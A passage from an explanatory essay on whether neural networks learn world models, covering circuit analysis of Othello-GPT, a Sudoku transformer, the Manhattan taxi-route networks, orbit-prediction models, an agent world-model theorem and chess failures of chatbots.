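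*Media Monitor* also reports two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processing. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's figures, since someone can label most neurons without understanding how they work together.

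The evidence from InceptionV1 weakens one important argument for superposition but does not refute the theory, because superposition is not the same as neurons having several meanings. For example, the vectors for a language model's tokens have to overlap even if each of its neurons has only one meaning.

If Cammarata is right, studying single neurons should reveal more than earlier work suggested, and researchers may need feature dictionaries less. But a neuron that responds to one clear feature does not necessarily represent a whole variable of the world. A place cell fires when a rat is in a particular area, for example, but it still takes many place cells to work out where the rat is.

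## Circuit analysis: how a network computes its picture of the world

Probes can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and editing the board's representation in those activations changes the moves the network predicts. Neither method explains how the network computes the board from a list of moves, or the legal moves from the board. To find out, researchers look for circuits, sets of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation.

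jylin04 and three co-authors did this in the interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024). Their best guess is that the network computes the board state with many independent rules of thumb, each covering a small part of the board. They could not rule out that it also learned a single compact algorithm.

### One rule for three squares

Their clearest example involves neuron 421 in layer 1 (of layers 0 to 7). If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 both hold pieces, this neuron shifts the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The three squares lie in a straight line from A4, and a player who moves to A4 often captures pieces along that line. Captured pieces belong to the player who has just moved, so they are "yours" from the next player's point of view.

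A companion note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces the rule step by step. In one game, the probe's output for C4 was ambiguous between "mine" and "yours" after layer 0, but correct after layer 1. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so one can measure how far each neuron moves the activations along the probe's direction. Neuron 421 contributed about 37% of the change. About 60% of its activation came from signals that A4 was the latest move, so this connection explains about 22% of the change (0.37 × 0.60). Two other neurons that affect the same line contributed another 30%.

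The note also examines what happened in 50 games when a player moved to A4.

| Contents of B4 and C4 after the move | Games | Neuron 421 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "yours" | 37 | Active | Correct push |
| At least one empty | 6 | Inactive | No push |
| Both occupied, at least one "mine" | 7 | Active | Wrong push, later corrected |

In five of the six games in the second row, B4 was empty. Three attention heads in layer 0 carry information about whether B4 appeared earlier in the transcript. If B4 did not appear, a neuron in layer 0 activates and suppresses neuron 421. In the seven games where the rule was wrong, the network settled on the right colours by layer 4.

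The rule applies only to this line, not to similar lines elsewhere on the board. One rule is little evidence about a whole network, but the probes' readings for many squares rise and fall repeatedly between layers 0 and 4, as one would expect if many imperfect rules were adding up and correcting one another.

### Neurons that detect legal moves

The second half of the computation, from the board to the legal moves, is easier to match to single neurons. The team counted 1,036 patterns that make a move legal. For instance, a move to an empty D3 is legal if D4 and D5 are "yours" and D6 is "mine". They found 610 neurons that each detected a group of patterns that make the same move legal, with an F1 score above 0.99 across 60,000 positions.

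Neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns by this strict standard, and 90.6% when the team accepted F1 scores above 0.9. The true coverage may be higher, because counting every possible line on the board gives 1,036 patterns only if the count includes 76 for the four central squares, which are full from the start and can never be played. If no neuron received credit for those 76, coverage of the remaining 960 is about 81% by the strict standard and 98% by the looser one.

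Removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by 1.5 percentage points on average, and changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03 points. In layer 7, removing a pattern neuron raised the probability of its move by 15 points. The layer 7 neurons seem to lower the probabilities of moves when earlier layers have raised them too much, perhaps because the network has to give all legal moves the same probability.

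Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. The move count is a useful shortcut because corners are impossible to reach in the first few moves and more likely to be legal late in the game.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with the output of their trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed the neurons or replaced them with averages.

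They also removed the neurons that respond to one particular pattern, then compared positions where that pattern made a move legal with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move's probability fell by 0.062 in the first kind of position and 0.031 in the second. It fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first kind and 0.8% of the second. The effect is specific to the pattern, but the network usually still gave the move a substantial probability, so these neurons are only part of the mechanism.

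Simple rules may fit some layers better than others. Zhiyuan Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained a network on a 6 × 6 board and replaced each MLP with a dictionary of sparse features. Rules could describe 58.1% of the first layer's features almost perfectly, but only 1.8% of the last layer's. Singh and colleagues studied neurons in a full-board network and found the most rule-like ones in layers 5 and 6. The two studies do not directly conflict, because they used different networks and units, but in both, much of the network does not fit short rules.

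### Copying colours from earlier moves

Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, describes a part of the computation that does not depend on single neurons. Most attention heads read mainly from either the current player's earlier moves or the opponent's. A piece that is "mine" at one move is "yours" at the next, so a head that copies a colour from the opponent's turn has to swap the label. Maar proposes that the heads together take a weighted average of each piece's colour over roughly the last ten moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the piece.

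In one example, the network had the colour of D3 wrong at move 18, although the piece there had flipped to black at move 16. At move 19, attention in layer 1 drew on the earlier flip and corrected the colour. Across 64,000 games, a simplified version of this mechanism gave the same colour as the real attention layers for 81.8% of occupied squares. Maar calls the simplified version a rough approximation of what the layers do.

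Maar then tested whether individual neurons compute the flips. Each rule specified a piece that ends a line, a direction, and the number of pieces to flip. At each move, Maar kept only the neurons assigned to the rules that applied and replaced the rest with their averages. If those neurons compute the flips, the right pieces should still flip. But the result was no better than replacing every neuron, except in later layers, where Maar had kept many neurons.

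Maar considers this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but notes that the test covered a very specific set of rules and that the code may have contained a bug. The rules on the list were also more exact than the best-documented one, the A4 rule, which ignores the colours of B4 and C4 and so would not have been included. The negative result therefore counts against a set of neurons that follow exact flipping rules, but much less against a large collection of cruder rules.

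### Why there may be no flip calculator

A programmer would probably track an Othello board with one routine that takes the current board and a move, works out which pieces flip, and runs once per move. In the discussion of jylin04's post, a reader explained why a transformer may be unable to use such a routine, even if it has a good model of the game.

At any position in the transcript, a layer can read only what earlier layers have computed at previous positions. Suppose the flip calculator were in layer 5. To process move 20, it would need the board after move 19, which is its own output at the previous position. That output is available only from layer 6 onwards, too late for layer 5 to use. Copying the calculator into every layer would not solve the problem, because each layer could advance the board by only one move, and a game can last 60 moves while the network has eight layers.

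The network therefore has to work from boards that are only partly computed. One way to do that is to apply rules that are usually right and correct their errors in later layers. Another is Maar's averaging of earlier colours. So the lack of a flip calculator may reflect the limits of the architecture, and it is weak evidence about whether the network represents the board.

Some kinds of state tracking have an orderly solution that fits in a few layers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. They found no evidence that the models worked through the rearrangements one at a time. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements into one, then combined the results in pairs, and so on. Each layer doubles the number of rearrangements covered, so seven layers are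 enough for 128.

Other models began with a shortcut, working out whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders. They then computed the rest in a similar way to the first group. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned. With either method, accuracy fell steeply once sequences passed a length close to that of the training data, but models without the shortcut tended to generalise better overall.

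It is unclear whether Othello allows such a solution. Two rearrangements always combine into a single rearrangement, whatever order the objects started in. But the effect of an Othello move depends on the colours already on the board, so two moves cannot be summarised as briefly.

### A Sudoku network that does not store the grid by cell

Sudoku is a useful contrast because its rules concern groups of cells. A player fills a 9 × 9 grid so that every digit from 1 to 9 appears once in each row, each column and each 3 × 3 box. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on transcripts of a program solving 2.7 million puzzles. Each transcript lists the clues, an end marker, and then the program's placements, including wrong guesses that it later undoes. On 150,000 new puzzles, the network filled 98.4% of cells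 correctly and solved 97.5% of grids.

The researchers trained linear probes on the activations at the end marker, after the network had read all the clues.

| What the probes predicted | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The digit in each cell | 81 | 80% |
| Which digits could still go in each cell | 729 | 100% |
| Which digits each row, column and box already contains | 243 | 100% |

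The second and third sets of probes seem to read the same underlying representation. Suppose the direction for "a 3 could go here" is the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one each for the cell's row, column and box. Two cells that share only a row would then have one vector in common and a cosine similarity of 1/3, while two that share a row and a box would have a similarity of 2/3. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured averages of about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to 0 for cells that share nothing.

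High probe accuracy is less impressive here than in Othello. A digit can appear only once in a row, so adding up the nine possible clues that would put a 3 in the first row shows whether that row contains a 3. A linear read-out of the raw clues would therefore succeed too, and by the criterion described earlier, the network did not learn this information. The same is true of the digit in each cell, which the clues give directly. Training did determine which of these facts the network kept in an easily readable form, and it kept the ones that decide which placements are legal.

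The network also uses them. In 300 positions, Kniazev and Fijalkow changed the activations to indicate that the digit the network was about to place was already in the cell's row, column and box. At most layers, this changed the network's first choice in about 99% of cases. After edits in the middle layers, the new first choice was usually a legal placement on the original grid, so the edit had not simply scrambled the network. They acknowledge that they tried only one type of edit.

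Some attention heads in the middle layers specialise in particular regions. One reads mainly from columns 4 to 6 and lowers the scores of digits that those columns already contain. When the researchers replaced this head's output with its average, the scores of illegal placements rose in those columns but not in a comparable region.

The last step depends on individual neurons. Sudoku players call a cell a naked single when only one digit can still go in it. In the final MLP, 91 neurons detect naked singles, each for one particular cell. Seventy-one cells have one such neuron and the other ten have two. An active neuron raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by nearly the same amount. The earlier layers have already ranked the right digit first among the nine in 98.77% of cases, so the neuron does not need to represent which digit is correct.

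To test these neurons, the researchers took 1,000 positions with two naked singles and set the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill to their average activations. The probability of that placement fell by 0.59, while the score for the other cell rose slightly. The network therefore has dedicated neurons for one kind of decision, which relies on a distributed representation of the grid. A search only for neurons or directions that represent the digit in each cell would have missed most of this. The results come from one network and one kind of puzzle, so it is unclear how common this arrangement is.

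### Does a bag of heuristics count as a world model?

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves. Mitchell and several collaborators had tried to disprove this result and failed. But by Mitchell's definition, a world model should also be abstract and take little work to use, and nobody has shown either for Othello-GPT. Mitchell argues that if the network relies on a bag of heuristics, it is more like Ptolemy's astronomy than an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions fairly well by adding circles to circles, but his system was hard to adapt. Rules about particular squares would also be hard to adapt, for example to a 10 × 10 board.

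Quanta Magazine makes a similar point with the parable of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man touches one part and mistakes it for the whole animal. In Quanta's comparison, researchers who look for a coherent Othello board inside a network find only disconnected pieces. This fits how Othello-GPT computes the board much better than how it represents the board. It is wrong about the representation, because linear probes recover all 64 squares with over 99% accuracy.

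The main reply to Mitchell rests on this distinction. The definition from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg sets no conditions on how a network arrives at its internal picture of the world. A network could have used its heuristics to compute the legal moves directly from the transcript, without representing the board. Othello-GPT's heuristics instead produce an accurate representation of the board, which later layers use.

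The rules also seem to contribute to one shared representation of the board. Singh and colleagues trained a probe for each square after layer 5, erased the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three answers, so there was no second linear copy of the board.

A long list of local rules also doesn't prove that the network missed the general principle. Another reader of jylin04's post pointed out that a short program for checking legal moves performs a long series of local checks when it runs. If a machine did all the checks at once, an observer would see many separate rules and no algorithm. If the network learned the general principle, its rules should form a complete and consistent set, rather than cover only the cases that were common in training.

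On the evidence so far, Othello-GPT has a world model in the sense that it tracks the state of the board and uses it, but it has not met Mitchell's stricter standard. The two sides would make different predictions about new situations. Suppose researchers trained a network only on games with no captures along the line from A4 to D4. A network that had learned what captures have in common should still update the board correctly when such a capture first occurs, while one with separate rules for each line should get those squares wrong and remain accurate elsewhere.

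The existing tests do not settle this. Li, Hopkins and colleagues withheld every game that opened with C5 from training, but the same local patterns could still appear in other games. Mitchell's 10 × 10 board is a harder test, though Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares and could not play on it without more training. Researchers could measure how much less training it needs than a new network.

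Chess offers some evidence that a network can apply learned rules in unfamiliar situations. The transformer in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), trained to imitate recorded moves, reliably followed the rules in positions very different from its training data, which is hard to explain if it had learned only the common cases. Its strategy adapted less well to variants such as Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, and Horde, in which one side has many pawns. Against human players on the website Lichess, however, it played Chess960 almost as well as ordinary chess.

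## Behavioural tests, and a street-map network judged from outside and from inside

Behavioural tests, such as giving a chess network unfamiliar positions, require no access to the network's activations. Anyone who can query a network can run them, even on commercial models whose weights are secret. But very different internal faults can produce the same wrong answer. A network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan illustrates this, because one team judged it by the routes it produced and another team later examined its activations.

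### Same state, same continuations

An obvious behavioural test is to count how often a network's next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented game to show how little this can prove. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns, which hold, say, 1,000 discs each, until every column is full. A column can contain from 0 to 1,000 discs, and playing there is illegal only when it is full. All seven columns are therefore open in (1000/1001)⁷ of all states, or 99.3%, and in those states even a program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, always makes a legal move.

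Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has the rules exactly right if, after every possible sequence, it accepts every legal next move and no others. A nearly perfect score on this test is much weaker evidence. Two boards can allow the same moves for hundreds of turns before a column fills on one of them, so a test of single moves will rarely distinguish a program that counts discs from one that doesn't.

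Their own tests look further ahead and are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with a finite number of states. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the same continuations are legal after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is legal after one and illegal after the other. The network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. The compression test takes two routes to the same state and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after each. The distinction test takes routes to two different states and checks whether the network correctly identifies the continuations that are legal after one but not the other. The random program fails the distinction test completely because it accepts every move on every board.

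### Directions for a taxi

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers that give driving directions. They used the pick-up and drop-off points of real New York taxi rides and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contains a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or southwest, but does not name the intersections along the way. One network learned from the shortest routes, one from the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and one from random walks. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

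| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 |

All three trained networks did very well by the usual standards. The one trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of starting points and destinations. But all three did poorly on compression. When two routes had reached the same intersection and had the same destination, the networks often accepted different continuations for each.

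The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. They collected its routes for 6,400 pairs of starting points and destinations, kept the real intersections, and added a false street only when they could not otherwise explain a route. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need bridges to cross over others. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional random mistakes could not explain the network's map.

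In the last test, the researchers forced the taxi to make detours. They sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated least likely, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Without detours, 99% of the random-walk network's routes were valid. That fell to 93% when each turn had a 50% chance of being replaced, and to 51% when the chance was 75%. The network trained on the shortest routes did much worse with detours. Its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, and to 6% when the chance was 10%.

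Vafa and colleagues also found that the Othello network trained on championship games did poorly on compression and distinction, while the one trained on random games did well on both. Language models had similar trouble with puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues determined the full arrangement, but its compression score was only 0.21.

They concluded that the Manhattan networks were very far from recovering the street map. But a linear probe could read the current intersection from the random-walk network's activations 99% of the time. Either the probe's success was weak evidence of a map, or the network had a good map and something else caused its mistakes.

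### Inside the same network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) analysed the network trained on random walks, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. For each intersection, they averaged the activations from rides that passed through it and subtracted the overall average to get a direction for that intersection. On new rides, they guessed that the taxi was at the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. At layer 18, this guess was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

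To test whether the network uses the position it encodes, they "teleported" the taxi from one intersection, X, to another, T, each one move from the destination but on different sides of it. After the taxi had reached X, they subtracted the direction representing X from the activations at layer 11 and added the one representing T. If the network uses its encoded position, it should then choose the move that leads from T to the destination. For 94.0% of the 4,202 intersections they could test, it did so in more than half of the scenes. In a comparison on 200 scenes, the network chose that move 93% of the time after this edit, 8% of the time when the edit used the directions of random intersections, and never without an edit.

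A map also has to represent which streets connect the intersections. The researchers trained one linear probe for each of the eight compass directions. Each probe used the activations at the current intersection to predict the direction in activation space that represents the intersection the taxi would reach by moving that way. At intersections left out of their training, the probes identified the correct next intersection in 89.2% of cases, including for moves the taxi did not make. Probes trained on shuffled answers did so in 0.03% of cases. The activations therefore contain information about where each available move would lead, not only about the current state.

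The network evidently keeps a running estimate of the taxi's position, which it updates mostly from recent positions rather than by adding up all the moves again each time. When the researchers erased position information from the activations at earlier moves, accuracy in decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on rides of about 30 moves. Erasing information about the earlier moves themselves left accuracy at 99.0%.

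Knowing where the taxi is and which turns are legal is not enough to reach a destination. For that, the network has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a circle in activation space that represents the direction from the taxi to its destination. They found it by sorting activations into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination. If μ_b is the average activation for group b, measured from the overall average, and θ_b is the bearing, the two axes of the circle are

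v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b and v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b.

The activations' components along these axes give the bearing with a median error of 18.1°. When the researchers set the compass to a chosen bearing, the taxi headed that way over the next 12 moves, also with a median error of 18.1°. Removing the compass left more than 99% of moves legal, but the taxi reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away only 23% of the time, down from 94%. Removing a random pair of axes had no such effect.

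### How the network loses its place

The network stores the 4,516 intersections in this analysis in superposition, and their directions are tightly packed. Only 244 of the residual stream's 1,600 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among these directions, and the average angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's is 48.1°.

This can make the network confuse intersections. Suppose the activations have a component of 500 along the direction for the taxi's true position. A neighbouring direction 48.1° away then has a component of 500 × cos 48.1°, or 334, even though the taxi isn't there. Noise would have to close a gap of 166 for the neighbour to become the stronger of the two. If the true signal falls to 244, which was the median in one common kind of failure, the gap shrinks to 81. The noise along any one direction is typically about 50 to 60, and there are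 thousands of directions, so one of them is then much more likely to overtake the true position.

Most confusions do no harm because intersections with the same set of legal moves tend to have similar directions, an arrangement Beckmann and colleagues call affordance packing. They sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves, and 91% of the directions were closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. If the network confuses two intersections with similar directions, the next move will usually be legal anyway, and the record of recent positions can then correct the error. In long test rides, the direction for a wrong intersection was strongest at 1.5% of steps, and the network recovered within five moves about two-thirds of the time.

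The network makes illegal moves more often in situations it rarely met in training. The pairs used to draw the implied map were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. In normal rides, the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go only 0.1% of the time. In the test rides, this figure was 5.4%, but these situations accounted for 57% of the rides that ended in an illegal move. The signal for the taxi's true position becomes much weaker in these situations. The researchers could cause illegal moves by weakening the signal and adding noise in states where the network had located the taxi correctly.

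They sorted most of the illegal moves into four kinds.

| Failure | Share of illegal moves | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | 29% | The signal is so weak that an almost unrelated intersection becomes strongest |
| Fatal slip | 25% | A somewhat similar intersection with different legal moves becomes strongest |
| Silent slip | 24% | The true intersection remains strongest, but others active at the same time promote an illegal move |
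| Give-up slip | 16% | Late in a ride, a signal to stop becomes active while the position signal is noisy |

If a weak position signal causes the failures, strengthening it should prevent them. After every move, the researchers added the direction for the taxi's true intersection at layer 11. The share of long rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, so about two-thirds of the failures disappeared. Success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691.

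This is strong evidence that the network's map is usable, since the edit supplied only the taxi's position and no information about streets. But the researchers had to supply the true position, so the experiment does not show that the network could have avoided the mistakes without help. Much also remains unexplained, because the edit removed only about a quarter of the failures under detours and about a third of the shortfall in compression.

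Beckmann and colleagues have a separate explanation for the low compression scores. They examined 146 pairs of routes to the same place, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the correct shared intersection could be identified from the activations at the end of each route, so the network's errors came later, during the long continuations. When the researchers kept pairs of routes fixed and moved only the destination, the compression score fell from 0.983 for destinations up to four moves away to 0.167 for those more than 60 moves away. The test therefore measures the difficulty of the rest of the journey as well as whether the network merges equivalent routes. Early in training, a smaller network had a compression score of 0.404 even though only 1.8% of its test rides stayed on real streets, because both routes led to the same wrong continuations.

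None of this contradicts the behavioural results. Vafa and colleagues defined recovering a world model as accepting exactly the legal sequences, and the network still does not do that. It is therefore a poor choice for directions in a city with many road closures. But it was a mistake to infer from the bad directions that the network's internal map was bad too.

### The networks trained on the shortest routes

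The other two Manhattan networks look much worse from the inside.

| Measure | Shortest | Shortest, altered lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Streets recovered by probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Median error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
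| Long rides without an illegal move | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Success under detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

Here the behavioural tests and the internal evidence agree. These networks can track direction but have only a poor map of the streets, and they still find the shortest route between most pairs of points they were tested on. Shortest routes cover a city less thoroughly than random walks, which may be why these networks learned much less about its streets than the networks trained on random walks.

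The first row probably makes their maps look worse than they are. In a separate experiment on the shortest-route network, a trained linear probe identified the current intersection 92.3% of the time, while comparing activations with averages identified it only 53.9% of the time. But edits along the probe's directions succeeded 20.5% of the time, compared with 35.5% for edits along the directions from the averages. So the network carries more information about its position than the table suggests, though neither method found a form of that information that the network uses reliably.

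Two smaller networks trained on random walks made fewer illegal moves than the large one, although their internal maps were no better overall. Beckmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how reliably the networks locate the taxi, since the small ones lost its position at most a third as often. The small networks also trained for six passes through the data, compared with one for the large network.

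The authors propose that researchers stop asking whether a network has a world model and instead study its "world modeling", meaning the separate abilities to represent an environment, keep track of its place there and use both to act. This is a useful way to describe the Manhattan network, which represents its environment well but keeps track of its place unreliably. During one training run, legal moves and the compass also developed before precise location. But we can still answer whether a network has a world model if we define the term. By the criteria of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the random-walk network has a learned, causal world model.

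Manhattan is an easy case for this kind of analysis because it has a few thousand intersections that never change, each move has only one possible result, and the researchers had a complete list of what to look for. Beckmann and colleagues leave open what else a network would need in a more complex world. Their methods also gave conflicting results at times. For one of the smaller networks, the probe recovered 94.8% of streets, but when the researchers injected an intersection's direction and fed in a move, the correct next intersection was among the five strongest only 17.5% of the time.

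### Orbits without the law of gravity

A network might also have learned the rules of one task without being able to apply them to another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to many other problems. The force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r is

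F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers then trained the network further on small datasets for new tasks. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should generalise from a few examples in a way that depends on the planets' masses, positions and velocities. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. It predicted forces in our solar system poorly after training on 1% of the true values. In a larger version of this task, the researchers used a program to search for formulas that described the network's answers. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered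 Newton's law from a model that was given the true masses and positions.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to the format of the data. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate token, so at the start of training the vectors for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for distant ones. A linear probe on the trained token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, too imprecise to compute distances well.

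They trained new transformers on simpler data, with a single planet and continuous coordinates. When a network was given the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it was given only the last two, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The network given 100 positions made better predictions, so Newton's approach was less necessary. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, a search for the variables a physicist would choose could have missed the ones the network represented.

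The result for force is less impressive than it looks. If a planet's last two positions are r₀ and r₁, its next position is r₂, and the time between observations is Δt, its acceleration is approximately (r₂ − 2r₁ + r₀) / Δt². This is a weighted sum of the network's two inputs and its output, so a linear probe can read the components of the force almost directly from a network that predicts well from two positions. Liu and colleagues did not edit these representations or repeat the test in which a network has to learn new tasks.

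Vafa and colleagues ran a similar transfer test on Othello. They assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a small sample, and checked how the networks labelled other transcripts. A transformer trained on Othello was no better than an untrained one at giving the same label to two transcripts of the same board (0.703 compared with 0.708), and worse at separating different boards (0.624 compared with 0.843). Networks were especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. The researchers concluded that networks carry over to new tasks something closer to the set of legal moves than to the board.

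The Manhattan network also groups places by their legal moves (affordance packing), yet it can tell nearly all the places apart. Such grouping therefore does not show that a network lacks the full state, and it may even protect the network from mistakes. But Beckmann and colleagues did not test how the Manhattan network learns new tasks, and their finding does not explain why the orbit network generalised so badly. Likewise, the edits to Othello-GPT do not imply that further training on another task would use its board representation.

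### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Good behaviour might prove that a world model is present, even if bad behaviour does not prove that one is missing. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem of this kind for agents that pursue goals in *General agents contain world models*. They use "world model" in the reinforcement learning sense, to mean the probabilities that an environment will move from one state to another after each action.

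Their method infers probabilities from an agent's choices. Suppose a robot pushes a door that opens with probability 0.3, and we want to estimate this number by watching the robot. We give it a goal it can achieve in two ways. It can press the left button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or press the right button and then have it open more than k times. A competent robot presses the button for the likelier outcome, so it should press right if k is 20 and left if k is 40. It will switch at a value of k close to 30, which gives an estimate of about 0.3. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole model.

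The theorem assumes that the agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 when n is 101, and at most 0.0068 when n is 10,001. So the choices of an agent that can pursue long enough goals must contain accurate information about its environment, even if the agent fails fairly often. But the bound is weak for rare events, because a small error can still be large compared with a tiny probability.

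The other assumptions are restrictive. The environment must have a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and its rules must not change. The agent must see the full state and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they see only in part, and it requires competence at fewer goals. In the fully visible case, a randomising agent's δ must be below 1/2. The original theorem does not cover agents whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their next action, because their choices can be optimal and still reveal nothing about the probabilities.

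Even where it applies, the theorem reveals little about the agent's internal workings. Richens and colleagues state that it proves a model is encoded in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem also does not specify where the information is stored. It would also hold for an enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal, although Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not count such a table as a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that one can regard even an action policy as implicitly containing a model, and the theorem supports that broad use of the term.

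The theorem also does not imply that an agent that fails lacks a world model. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could have learned a good world model and still fail because it plans badly, in which case probes might find the model that their method misses. The Manhattan network failed for a different reason, but it is a real example of unreliable behaviour despite a good internal map.

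### The argument from failures

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), Marcus argued that large language models lack world models, and that this explains many of their errors. He defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some part of the world. Ordinary chess programs have one, because they store the position of every piece and update it after each move. No one can point to a comparable data structure in a language model.

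His main example is chess. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen cannot jump over a knight, then tried to make that move in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves within a few turns. Marcus also played tic-tac-toe against xAI's Grok 3 with the letters y and z in place of X and O. Grok 3 lost, but it did not detect his three in a row and kept playing.

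These failures deserve more weight than failures under forced detours, because they occurred in ordinary play of games whose rules the models could state. They are good evidence that the models did not maintain a reliable representation of the board and apply the rules to it. That matters more to anyone relying on a system than whether a probe can find a board in its activations. A representation that fades late in a game also would not meet Marcus's definition, which includes stability.

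But the models may have had some representation of the board despite these failures. The Manhattan network also made illegal moves that made it seem to lack a map, and strengthening its position signal prevented most of them in the long test rides. Marcus also wrote that he knew of only one solid result showing that a generative system maintained a full world model, the one for Othello. By then, researchers had found board representations in a network trained on chess and maze representations in others. But those were small networks that each learned a single domain, so these findings do not refute his claim about the reliability of general-purpose chatbots.

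Later tests show that the problem with chess continued after his examples. In *LLM Chess* (2025), many leading models struggled to finish games or win consistently against a weak opponent, though reasoning models did clearly better. *ChessArena* (2026) describes more than 800 games involving 13 language models. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like an amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random.

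These results do not settle how the leading models of late 2026 would do, because o3 and Grok 3 are now several generations old. Winning is also an imperfect measure of whether a model tracks the board, since a player can know where every piece is and still choose bad moves. Even illegal moves can be misleading. Saplin's leaderboard of language models playing chess gives each model a list of the legal moves, so an illegal reply there mainly reflects a failure to follow instructions. A better test of Marcus's claim would withhold that list, start from positions unlike those in recorded games, and count how many moves a model makes before its first illegal one.

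## What the absence of a dedicated cell or module does and does not show

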